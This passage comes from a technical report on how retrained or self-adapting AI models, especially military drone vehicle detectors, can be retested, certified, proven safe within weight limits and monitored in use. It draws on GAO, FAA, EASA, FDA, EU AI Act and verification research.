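Testing an update also depends on someone noticing that the weapon or its surroundings have changed. The directive requires the armed services to provide for this monitoring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published evidence on how Pentagon AI projects approach it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the department carries out its policy on responsible AI. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 projects, at least one of which was for automatic target recognition. The department had reported 378 uses of AI in all. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their project's requirements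 did not align with the department's responsible AI principles, which encourage monitoring but are not binding.

Ten answers are too few to show how common the problem is. Even in a random sample, three out of 10 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and GAO did not choose these projects at random. Some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet. "Don't know" also does not mean "no". The published accounts do not link the three answers to weapons or to models that learn in use.

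The survey does show that the official responsible for a project already under way may not know whether anyone will monitor the system later. Monitoring can reveal domain shift in a model that never changes, and it may be the only way to discover that the version of an adapting model in use is no longer the one that passed the tests.

The office that should help with this had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the staffing, but its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

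### What other countries have agreed to

The United States explicitly addressed learning systems in a weaker document, its November 2023 Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. Under the final text, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, states should use "processes such as monitoring" to ensure that the critical safety features of "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI have not been degraded.

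The directive also contains the phrase about safety features, but it requires testing, whereas the declaration mentions monitoring only as an example of what a state might do. Monitoring suits a model that changes every two seconds, too often for anyone to stop and test it. However, monitoring may find a fault only after the drone has acted on it. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that the declaration is not legally binding, so a state can ignore it without breaking a treaty.

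Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014. The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The talks work by consensus, so these same governments would all have to agree to a binding rule on retesting.

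## Two civil approaches: frozen models in aviation, changes approved in advance in medicine

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices also have to decide what happens to an approval when somebody retrains the model. Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States expect a model to stay fixed in service and want new evidence for each retrained version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a set of future changes together with the device, so the manufacturer can make them without applying again. The medical method would suit a drone unit that retrains its detector every few days, but it requires time and labelled data that such a unit often lacks.

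### Learned AI and learning AI

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the 2024 plan by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for AI aboard aircraft, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A drone with fixed weights carries learned AI, even if its ground crew installs a retrained model between flights. A drone that updates its weights in flight carries learning AI, and one that lands, retrains itself and takes off again probably does too, because the roadmap's test is whether the designer directly controls the algorithm.

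Each new version of a learned model has to go through safety assurance, and the FAA notes that this work limits how often a developer can release updates. The agency accepts that frequent updates can be useful, since data from service can expose faults quickly. It wants future assurance methods to be "sufficient and proportional" for a revision, which could allow a lighter check of a small change, but its roadmap doesn't describe one.

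The FAA writes that nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so assurance has to address the learning process. It treats this as a research topic and suggests new regulations may be necessary, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. The roadmap is a plan rather than a rule. In late September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject.

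The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article on the agency's draft AI rules, that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers are to retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change process. EASA also expects operators to monitor the model in service so that they notice if it gets worse.

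### Draft rules and an unfinished standard

EASA's AI rules are not yet in force. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It sets general requirements for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

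120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone blog, explains that the draft excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The exclusion leaves the developer of a drone that learns in flight without a set of requirements to meet, and so without an ordinary route to approval, though it is not quite a ban.

EASA's notice (2026) says a new draft of its AI concept paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present. Neither addition requires learning in flight, because a developer can do the trial and error in a simulator and freeze the weights before take-off.

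A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, is writing the technical standard that developers would follow. It will be published as both ARP6983 and ED-324. According to the committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only "non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, because allowing "only supervised offline learning" limits risk.

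The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A later issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

The draft standard assesses a model and the data processing needed to run it as a single item, called a "machine learning constituent". AdaptFly alters the input with prompts, and some trackers recalculate the stored averages in their normalisation layers. Both would probably count as changes to the constituent, so the standard would still apply even though the learned weights stay the same.

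### Evidence for a fixed model

Engineers traditionally draw aircraft development as a V: requirements go down one side, and tests of each requirement come up the other. EASA's version has a W shape, because training a model needs its own cycle of work and checking inside the larger one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises what EASA's guidance asks for. Put in order, the process for a drone's vehicle detector would look like this:

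1. The developer defines the operational design domain, for example daylight flights between 50 and 120 metres over farmland and villages, without snow.
2. The developer collects images that represent this domain, records where they came from, and keeps the training and test images independent.
3. After training, the developer tests the model against its requirements, including in rare and difficult conditions, and estimates how well the results will carry over to new images.
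4. The developer converts the model for the drone's computer and tests the installed version, since conversion can alter its outputs.
5. The operator watches for declining performance in service.

The estimate in step 3 is called a generalisation bound. A simple one, valid with 95 percent confidence for a single fixed model, is

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √( ln 20 ÷ (2 × number of test images) )

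If a detector gets 5 percent of 10,000 images wrong, the second term adds 1.2 percentage points, so its true error rate is at most 6.2 percent. This bound holds only if the images are independent, come from the conditions in which the drone will fly, and played no part in choosing the weights. If a unit trains 20 versions and keeps the one that does best on these images, the margin grows to 1.7 points. The formula no longer holds if engineers use one version's results to adjust the next.

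An overall error rate can hide a gap, such as poor detection at dusk over wet roads. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the operating domain contains no such gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking each one. If a developer divides six conditions, such as height, light and ground cover, into five bands each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes, and testing each box with 30 images takes 468,750 images. Ten conditions would make nearly 10 million boxes, which is why the paper treats coverage as an open engineering problem.

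A drone computer processing 30 images a second could rerun this test after retraining in about four hours and twenty minutes. Collecting new images would take far longer, as with Scaleout's benchmark. Adding snow as a sixth kind of ground cover would create 3,125 new boxes and require 93,750 more images, most of them from weather the unit has only just encountered.

### Which evidence lapses with the old weights

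Neither agency has published a list of what a developer can reuse after retraining. The table shows how the logic of their process would apply to an update that improves the detector within its approved conditions and to one that also extends it to snow.

| Evidence | Retrained for the same conditions | Retrained to add snow |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the operating conditions | Still valid | Needs rewriting |
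| Records of training data | Need an entry for the new images | Need an entry, and proof that the images represent snow |
| Test images | Reusable, if kept out of the retraining | Reusable, but with new snow images |
| Results for the trained model | Lapse | Lapse |
| Results for the installed model | Lapse | Lapse |
| Evidence on the computer and its ordinary software | Mostly still valid | Mostly still valid |
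| Safety assessment | Valid if its assumed error rates still hold | Needs review |

The update invalidates all the test results, even if it changes only a few weights. The FAA points out that nobody can trace a network's weights to particular requirements, so an engineer cannot argue that a changed weight affects only performance in snow and skip retesting the other requirements.

The draft standard also has no intermediate status for a slightly altered model. According to SAE International & EUROCAE, a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, with allowance for documented open problems.

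### How far this reaches small drones

EASA intends its AI rules to affect drones eventually. EASA's terms of reference for the work include manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among the affected parties, and list the regulation on U-space, Europe's traffic management for drones. But the second proposal, which will connect the general requirements to existing aviation law, is still to come. Europe's current drone rules also let people fly light drones, low and within sight, without any authorisation, so if no authority approved the original model, there is no approval for retraining to invalidate.

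The FAA considers small drones good for gaining experience because their failures usually do less harm. Aviation standards grade the rigour of development from level A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to level E, for those with no effect on safety. The roadmap suggests that level D may suit a system whose failure could make a small drone lose control. At level D, a detector that steers a small drone would need much less evidence than one that steers an airliner, and would fall within the draft standard, which covers systems up to level C.

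These levels measure danger from the aircraft, such as a crash. If a detector only marks vehicles on an operator's screen, it can mistake a bus for a tank without affecting the flight, so the aviation process might assign the detector level E. EASA's rules also do not cover military aircraft. An armed force could use the civil process for testing a retrained model, but it would have to decide for itself how serious the consequences of a wrong report are.

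### Changes authorised before they happen

Makers of medical software also face domain shift, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. The FDA lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application. Ropes & Gray considers this particularly useful for devices designed to evolve (*FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024).

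The modifications have to be specific, limited and verifiable. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, gives better measured performance, compatibility with more kinds of input, and performance for a defined group of patients as examples from the guidance. Take compatibility with more inputs. Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-ray images from one make of scanner and expects customers to buy another make. Its plan might contain the following:

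- The description of modifications allows the company to retrain the software for the second scanner, but not to add new body parts or diagnoses.
- The modification protocol fixes how many images from the second scanner the company must collect and who labels them. It also sets the lowest acceptable detection rate on those images, the largest acceptable loss on images from the first scanner, and the way the company installs the update and informs users.
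- The impact assessment weighs the benefit for hospitals with the new scanner against the risk that retraining makes the software miss fractures on the old one, and explains how the tests would reveal this.

If the retrained software fails the test on the old scanner, the company cannot release it under the plan. Ballard Spahr notes that a change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan, or if it cannot follow the plan's methods or cannot meet its acceptance criteria.

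The plan must also state whether updates are automatic or manual, global or local, and how often they may occur. A global update gives every device the same new version, while local updates can leave each hospital with its own. The FDA thus asks about automatic updates, whereas EASA's draft excludes learning in operation, but this does not mean the FDA will approve them. The "verifiable" requirement is hard to satisfy for a system like Remembrall, whose frequent automatic updates may turn out differently with each random seed.

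Lawyers give different dates for the final guidance. Ropes & Gray date it to 4 December 2024, while Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, calls that version initial and dates the final one to 18 August 2025. The August version is probably a reissue, because Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, described a final text in February 2025. Baumhardt found that the required parts of a plan had changed little from the earlier draft, though the scope had widened from machine learning to AI-enabled device software in general. The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in statute.

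In both aviation and medicine, a developer can retrain a model offline and test it before release. The main difference is that an aviation authority expects evidence about the new version, whereas the FDA judges the update procedure in advance and leaves the manufacturer to apply it. The medical method is faster, but if the authorised tests have a weakness, a series of bad updates can be released before the FDA sees any of them.

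### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, has a similar provision. Article 43 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have it assessed again after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later operation. A detector that trains on its own confident detections creates this kind of feedback loop.

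However, these provisions have little effect on most of the drones in this account. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civil aviation, it works through EASA's rules instead of applying in full. EASA says its proposal responds to Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, which contains Article 15. The rule on predetermined changes is in Section 5, so EASA does not have to copy it.

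The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. In the original text, the requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as employment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the Act's consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.

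### A change plan for a drone's detector

An armed force could adapt the FDA's plan format. The US test director, for example, might use such a plan to decide in advance what retesting a routine update needs. Suppose a reconnaissance drone's detector marks vehicles for an operator, and a ground node retrains the detector between flights. The numbers below are illustrative.

The description of modifications would set the limits:

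- The unit may retrain the detector to find the approved classes of vehicle in new terrain, weather or light. A new class, a new camera or any use of the detector for steering needs a separate approval.
- Retraining may change only the last layers, which turn features into boxes and scores. The earlier layers and the stored averages in the normalisation layers stay as approved.
- Updates are manual and local, with no more than one release a day at each site.
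- Every update starts from the approved weights, never from the previous update.

The modification protocol would govern each update:

- The training images come from at least five flights. No single object or minute of video supplies more than 2 percent of them, and two people label each image independently.
- The node tests the converted weights on the same type of computer that the drone carries.
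- On 10,000 approval images that nobody at the site can edit, negative flips stay below 1 percent in every class.
- On 200 independent local pictures of vehicles, none of them used in training, the detector misses no more than four.
- On recordings of empty ground, it raises no more false alarms than the approved model.
- Somebody who did not label the images authorises the release.
- The drone keeps a copy of the approved weights. It restores them if the operator orders it, if the new file fails an integrity check, if the drone leaves the area the local pictures cover, or after seven days.

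The impact assessment would cover what happens if these checks fail. A missed vehicle might put troops at risk, and a bus reported as a tank might lead a commander to order a strike on civilians. The developer would have to show how each test reduces those risks and what the operator does after the drone restores earlier weights that work badly in snow.

Some of these limits have drawbacks. Retraining only the last layers makes an update easier to test, but if snow affects the earlier layers, successive candidates will fail the local test and the unit will need a broader approval. Starting each time from the approved weights keeps mistakes from accumulating across updates, but the node must keep the earlier images and train on them again. A plan could also cap how much each weight may change, but this helps only if someone can show what the cap guarantees about the outputs.

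### Few labels, little time and an opponent

A medical company can spend months gathering images from many hospitals, while a reconnaissance unit may have only a day. A later scan or operation may confirm a diagnosis, but the unit may never find out whether the object in its picture was a tank or a decoy.

The number of labels matters in the plan's local test because a unit with few labels must either reject many good updates or accept more bad ones. Suppose the detector must miss fewer than 5 percent of vehicles, and the unit wants no more than a 5 percent chance of accepting one that misses exactly 5 percent. With 200 labeled pictures, the unit can allow at most four misses. A detector that misses only 3 percent meets the requirement but would fail this test about 72 percent of the time. With 1,000 pictures, the unit could allow 38 misses, and the same detector would pass about 94 percent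 of the time.

The plan cannot be used for updates in flight. No one can collect and label 200 pictures between updates half a minute apart, and no second person is on board to authorise the release. An automatic plan would have to replace both steps with checks that software can run without labels, which are weaker evidence that the detector names objects correctly.

Going back to the approved version is also easier in a hospital. If the company withdraws its fracture software, a radiologist can still read the X-ray. The reconnaissance drone's operator can also work from the video without boxes, though more slowly. A drone that steers by its detector needs some other way to fly safely. Otherwise, going back may replace a bad new model with an old one that already fails in the current conditions.

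An enemy can alter what a drone sees to corrupt its next update, whereas patients do not normally alter their X-rays for that purpose. The plan above allows retraining for new terrain, weather and light, so it does not cover trucks that the enemy has painted with zebra stripes. The authority could add "new camouflage", but nobody can specify in advance which patterns will appear, and the wider wording would also allow retraining on images of objects that the enemy painted to mislead the detector.

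Updates to a military drone also require more secrecy than updates to a medical device. The FDA's guidance covers how manufacturers should tell users about updates, and this openness helps hospitals notice problems. An opponent who learned a drone's acceptance tests could design decoys that the tests do not cover. If the drone also restored its old weights whenever its detections looked abnormal, an opponent who knew the trigger could set it off when the unit most needed the new model.

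## Proving in advance which weight changes are safe

Before deployment, researchers can compute a region of weights within which every model provably meets a stated requirement. Software then limits each update to that region. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), by Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, including Matthew Wicker of Imperial College London, is the main work on this approach. Because the proof covers the whole region, nobody has to check each new model against that requirement, even if the drone updates its model in flight.

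### A safe region for one score

Suppose a detector turns two measurements of an object, x₁ and x₂, into the score 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and reports a vehicle when the score is above zero. An object with x₁ = x₂ = 1 gets a score of 2. If retraining can change both weights and the constant by up to ε each, the worst case is that all three fall by ε, which lowers the score by ε × 1 + ε × 1 + ε = 3ε. The score therefore stays positive as long as ε is below 2/3, whatever images the detector retrains on.

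Including an object that is harder to detect shrinks the region of safe weight changes. An object that measures 0.2 and 0.8 scores only 0.2, and its score can fall by 2ε, so protecting it as well requires ε below 0.1. The proof covers only the listed objects. With ε at 0.09, an unlisted object that measures 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.1 at first but can drop to −0.044, so an update within the region could make the detector miss it.

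### The definition

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set of weights, T, that contains the approved weights and satisfies

for every set of weights θ in T: average of φ(θ) over the operating conditions ≤ δ

Here φ measures a model's error on one image, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and δ is the highest acceptable average error. With δ at 0.05, every model in the region is right at least 95 percent of the time.

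A safe region exists only if the approved model itself meets the requirement. A region containing only the approved weights fits the definition but allows no updates, so the researchers look for the largest region they can prove safe. Searching every possible shape is impractical, so they use a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

The definition sets no condition on the new training data, so poisoned images cannot push a model below the stated standard while its weights stay in the region. They can still do harm that the requirement doesn't cover.

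### How interval bounds pass through a network

A box contains infinitely many models, so software cannot test them one by one. Instead, it replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates with the ranges, a method known as interval bound propagation. Suppose a weight lies within 0.1 of 2 and the value it multiplies lies within 0.2 of 3. The product then lies within

2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72

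of 6, or between 5.28 and 6.72. The program adds up such ranges for each neuron, applies the neuron's simple non-linear step to both ends, and passes the result to the next layer. At the output, it takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. The image counts as correct only if the correct class still wins. The whole calculation costs at most about four times as much as ordinary inference.

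The true output always lies inside the calculated range, but the range is often much too wide, mainly because the program treats linked values as independent. Suppose an early neuron outputs a value between 0.9 and 1.1, two later neurons copy it, and the network subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always zero, but the program calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two copies as independent. Such errors grow as a network gets deeper and wider. Averaging over images loosens the bound further, because the program assumes the worst model in the box for each image separately, even if no single model is the worst for all of them.

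Uncertainty in an early weight passes through every later layer, so it widens the output ranges the most. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the box is therefore likely to be narrower for early layers than for late ones, and in a deep network the early layers may be unable to change at all.

### Computing the box and keeping updates inside it

The program uses gradients to widen the box in small steps. A penalty grows whenever the worst-case accuracy in the box falls below the requirement, and this pushes the limits back in. During the search, the program uses the probability that the model gives to the correct class instead of accuracy, because accuracy jumps whenever a prediction changes and so has no useful gradient. It then checks the finished box against real accuracy.

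In one test, the boxes that left the most room for learning a new task were smaller ones found early in the search. Later steps made the boxes larger, but seemed mostly to widen the limits on weights that had little effect on the output. The program therefore saves several boxes during the search, and retraining can use whichever suits the new data best.

During retraining, software projects each proposed update back into the box by setting any weight that has crossed a limit to that limit.

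In the toy detector from the first section, the approved weights are 0.5 and 0.4, and the desert truck, which measures 1 and 0.5, must score at least 0.6. If each weight may move by up to 0.06, the truck's score cannot fall below 0.61. The correction for the water tank had moved the weights to 0.32 and 0.22, and projecting them back into the allowed range gives 0.44 and 0.34. The detector still finds the truck, but the tank scores 0.78, so the false alarm remains.

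No other box would solve this. With weights of 0.8 and −0.3, for instance, the model gets both objects right. But any box that contains those weights and the approved ones also contains 0.5 and −0.3, which give the truck a score of only 0.35. The weights that score the truck high enough form a half-plane with a slanted edge, which a box cannot match. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention that slanted shapes called zonotopes might fit better, but they work out the method in detail only for boxes.

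### How much a model can learn inside the box

The researchers tested the method on a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They trained it to recognise two handwritten digits, computed a box that protected this skill, and then trained it on two more digits. In the hardest version of the test, where the network had to choose among all the digits it had seen, it recognised the new digits only 20 percent of the time with a plain box.

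The model learned more when the researchers froze some of the weights before searching for a box over the rest. When they chose the frozen weights using only the old digits, average accuracy on the new ones reached at most 39 percent. When they used a small sample of the new digits to find which weights the new task would need, and froze 82.5 percent of the weights, the average rose to 73 percent. Accuracy varied widely across the 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points. Freezing 95 percent of the weights cut the average to 7 percent or less. To use this method on a drone, the approving authority would have to guess the next conditions and collect some images of them before computing the box.

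Learning both pairs of digits took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. By these figures, the box accounts for slightly less than half of the extra time, although the researchers attribute most of it to the box. They used a server with two powerful GPUs. A developer could compute the box on such a server, but the drone would still have to do the slower training.

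For colour photographs, they used ResNet18, a much larger network, but computed a box only for the classifier at its end. They did the same with classifiers for hate speech and sentiment built on fixed features from large language models. Accuracy was generally close to that of standard methods against forgetting, which offer no guarantee. These tests show that the method can protect a large system if only a small final part of it learns, but not that it can handle changes throughout a large network.

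*InTAct* (2025), a related proposal, limits the values that pass between layers rather than limiting the weights. It gives a separate guarantee for each layer, which avoids some of the excess caution that comes from carrying ranges through the whole network.

### One margin for every model in the box

The definition refers to an average over operating conditions, but the program uses only a finite set of images. The same margin as in the bound for a fixed aviation model corrects for this, but here it does not grow with the number of versions. The program calculates one worst-case figure for the whole box, so one margin covers every model in it, including models not yet trained.

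This holds only if the images were not used to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for images held out of training, but their published procedure uses the same dataset to train the model and to compute its box. An authority should therefore certify the finished box on fresh images.

### Reusing an earlier proof

A ground node could instead let retraining change the weights freely and then verify each new model. Most research on verifying networks proves that a network will not change its answer when every pixel changes slightly, for instance by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255.

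A common type of neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If the pixels can vary, the program may be unable to determine which of the two a neuron will do. When the resulting ranges are too loose to show whether the property holds, the program picks one such neuron and examines the two cases separately, then splits those cases again if necessary. With enough time, this method, called branch and bound, either proves the property or finds a counterexample, but 20 undecided neurons can produce more than a million cases.

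*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that reuses the way the old model's proof split the problem into cases. IVAN starts with the cases that completed the old proof, drops splits that helped little, and checks the new weights on each remaining case. In the paper's small worked example, this takes three checks instead of nine. The new proof is as reliable as one made from scratch, because IVAN reuses only the old proof's splits, not its results.

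IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons. Most of the updates in these tests only rounded the weights to fewer digits, which usually changes a model much less than learning a new environment does. The researchers also changed every weight at random, with these results:

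| Network | Neurons | Speed-up, weights changed by 2% | By 5% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, basic | 4,852 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

A figure below 1 means that reusing the old proof was slower than starting again, which happened for four of the five networks with the 10 percent change. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2 percent change is larger overall than the changes made in practical fine-tuning, which often affects only some layers. They did not test this on models that had learned from new images. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also concludes that the benefit depends on the size of the change.

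For updates to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues also derive a safe distance in advance:

largest safe change = proof margin ÷ (length of the output test × greatest length of the feature list)

Each length here, including the length of the weight change, is the square root of a sum of squares. Suppose the proof shows that "truck" beats "bus" by at least 2 points, and the features entering the last layer never have a length above 10. Comparing the two scores means multiplying one by 1 and the other by −1, so the output test has length √2. The proof then still holds after any weight change of length up to 2 ÷ (1.41 × 10) = 0.14. This also defines a safe region of weights, but the region is a ball instead of a box.

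### More recent speed-ups

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the latest large speed-up in re-verifying networks with changed weights in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*. Their tool, Olive, also reuses the old proof but checks the cases most likely to contain a counterexample first. They tested it on 1,445 problems and 15 altered networks with 512 to 6,756 neurons. The average speed-up over verifying from scratch ranged from 1.7 to 36 times across the networks, but was below 8 times for 13 of the 15.

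Most of Olive's advantage over IVAN came on problems where the property was false. When the property was true, the two tools took about the same time, because a proof has to cover every case, regardless of order. A ground node could use Olive to reject bad candidates sooner, but approving a good one would take about as long as with IVAN. If one proof takes ten seconds and the authority requires one for each of 10,000 images, the proofs take almost 28 hours in total, or between 11 and 12 hours with IVAN's average speed-up for image classifiers.

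*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, March 2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times from recording combinations of neuron states that cannot occur. Those records apply to several questions about one set of weights, so a verifier can't reuse them after the model is retrained.

A statistical guarantee works for much larger networks. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If the old model answers "truck" on at least 90 percent of the copies, and the new model disagrees with it on at most 1 percent, then the new model answers "truck" on at least 89 percent. The guaranteed tolerance to changes in the image shrinks only from 1.28 to 1.23 times the noise level. The method was up to 4.1 times as fast as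 repeating the full test, and it handled ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. But the guarantee is for the most common answer over noisy copies, so a drone would have to run its network many times on every frame. These tests, too, used rounded or trimmed networks, which rarely disagree with the original, while a model retrained for snow might disagree often.

Cheng and Yan's earlier study, *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), came closer to a drone's situation. It gives conditions under which a proof still holds after fine-tuning, or for newly encountered images, when only a small part of the network is analyzed again. Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that used a neural network to pick its next waypoint from a camera image.

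### No formula for an ambulance

All these methods need a requirement that a computer can check, and some tasks have one. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the box method to a program that learns to cross a frozen lake, represented as a four-by-four grid, without falling into a hole. The rule that moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe is easy to write, and software can list every square and every unsafe move.

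The researchers then trained the program on a second lake with holes in other places. When trained without a safe region, it chose a safe move in only 88 percent of the risky squares on the first lake, and 10 percent of its runs there avoided the holes. With the region, both figures were 100 percent. Both versions mastered the second lake, but the proof covers only the first, so safety on the second depends on what the program learned there.

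A drone's images do not come with such a rule. Even the nano-drone's small greyscale frame has 15,360 pixels with 256 levels each, far too many combinations to list. Nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that show an ambulance, and such a formula would make the neural network unnecessary. The pixel property used in most proofs is easy to write, but proving it does little to show that the detector recognises objects correctly. A detector can give the same wrong answer under tiny brightness changes, and snowfall alters an image by far more than 2 levels out of 255.

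In practice, people therefore state the requirement through labelled examples, as in an ordinary test, and the proof has the same weaknesses as such a test. A model can score well on average and still miss every ambulance, and a proof based on summer pictures doesn't cover snow. A box that preserves performance in the old conditions can also be too small for the model to learn the new ones, as the toy detector and the 20 percent result show.

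A proof can be useful even if it only rules out hidden damage to the few old skills that matter most. For example, software can check the requirement "Never score any of these 5,000 pictures of ambulances and buses as a tank" without a definition of an ambulance. The proof would also hold if the training data contained decoys, which an ordinary test before the update cannot guarantee. This is a good argument for using proofs to protect old skills, but the new skill would still need just as much testing.

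### What a drone detector would need

None of these studies proves anything about an object detector, and proving that changes to a whole detector are safe looks out of reach for now. A first layer that turns a 640 by 640 pixel image into 16 maps of 320 by 320 has 1.6 million neurons. The largest network in the IVAN and Olive tests had 9,508 in total.

The task is much easier if only the weights that turn final features into class scores may change. The features of each reference image then stay fixed, as in the nano-drone's last-layer update, so the program can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores without the bounds loosening from layer to layer. If the weights that position the detector's boxes also stay fixed, the candidate boxes don't move. The proof would still have to include the software that discards overlapping boxes, because that software uses the scores to decide which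 box to keep.

The developer would then compute the limits from one set of pictures of ambulances and buses and certify them on another 5,000. If no model within the limits scores any of the second set as a tank, the authority can be 95 percent confident that each permitted model makes this mistake on fewer than 0.06 percent of such vehicles. That figure holds only if the pictures are independent and conditions are like those in the pictures. Each further protected behaviour, such as finding known types of tank, adds its own limits, and the update must stay within all of them.

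The installed software has to match the proof. The stored averages in the normalisation layers must stay fixed, because changing them would change the features the proof assumes. Rounding weights to whole-number levels can move each one by up to half a level, so the developer should tighten every limit by that amount. The drone must also store two numbers for each adjustable weight, which would take about 61 kB in full precision for a last layer the size of the nano-drone's. Even that drone could hold this much.

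Before relying on the limits on weight changes, the developer should retrain the detector within them on recorded footage of snow, dusk and unfamiliar ground. If accuracy barely improves, the limits are too tight, and such conditions will need a broader update with full retesting. If accuracy does improve, the unit can use its few labelled local pictures to test the new skill, while the proof covers the old skills selected for protection. In-flight monitoring should look for faults that neither the test nor the proof covers.

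## Catching a bad update in use: alarms, fallback and records

A drone that updates its model in flight can start using a bad version even if the developer tested the update procedure and limited how much the weights can change. The remaining safeguards are an alarm for falling accuracy, a fallback that keeps the aircraft safe, and a record that lets investigators reconstruct the update. All three need information from outside the adapting model, and a small drone has little of it.

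### Estimating errors without labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) introduces an alarm for models that adapt during use. The alarm is meant to sound when the model's average error since deployment exceeds its error on the original kind of data by more than a set tolerance, which was 5 percentage points in most of the tests. Without labels, the software cannot count mistakes, so it counts uncertain predictions instead. Uncertainty is 1 minus the highest class probability, so if a model gives an object a probability of 0.6 of being a truck and 0.4 of being a bus, its uncertainty is 0.4.

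Some uncertain predictions are right and some confident ones are wrong. For any threshold that separates uncertain from confident predictions,

error rate = share uncertain − share uncertain but right + share confident but wrong

In the field, the software can measure only the first term. It estimates the rest from labelled images of the original conditions:

estimated minimum error = share uncertain in the field − share uncertain but right on the original images

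This is a true minimum only if the share of field predictions that are uncertain but right is no greater than the same share on the original images plus the share of field predictions that are confident but wrong.

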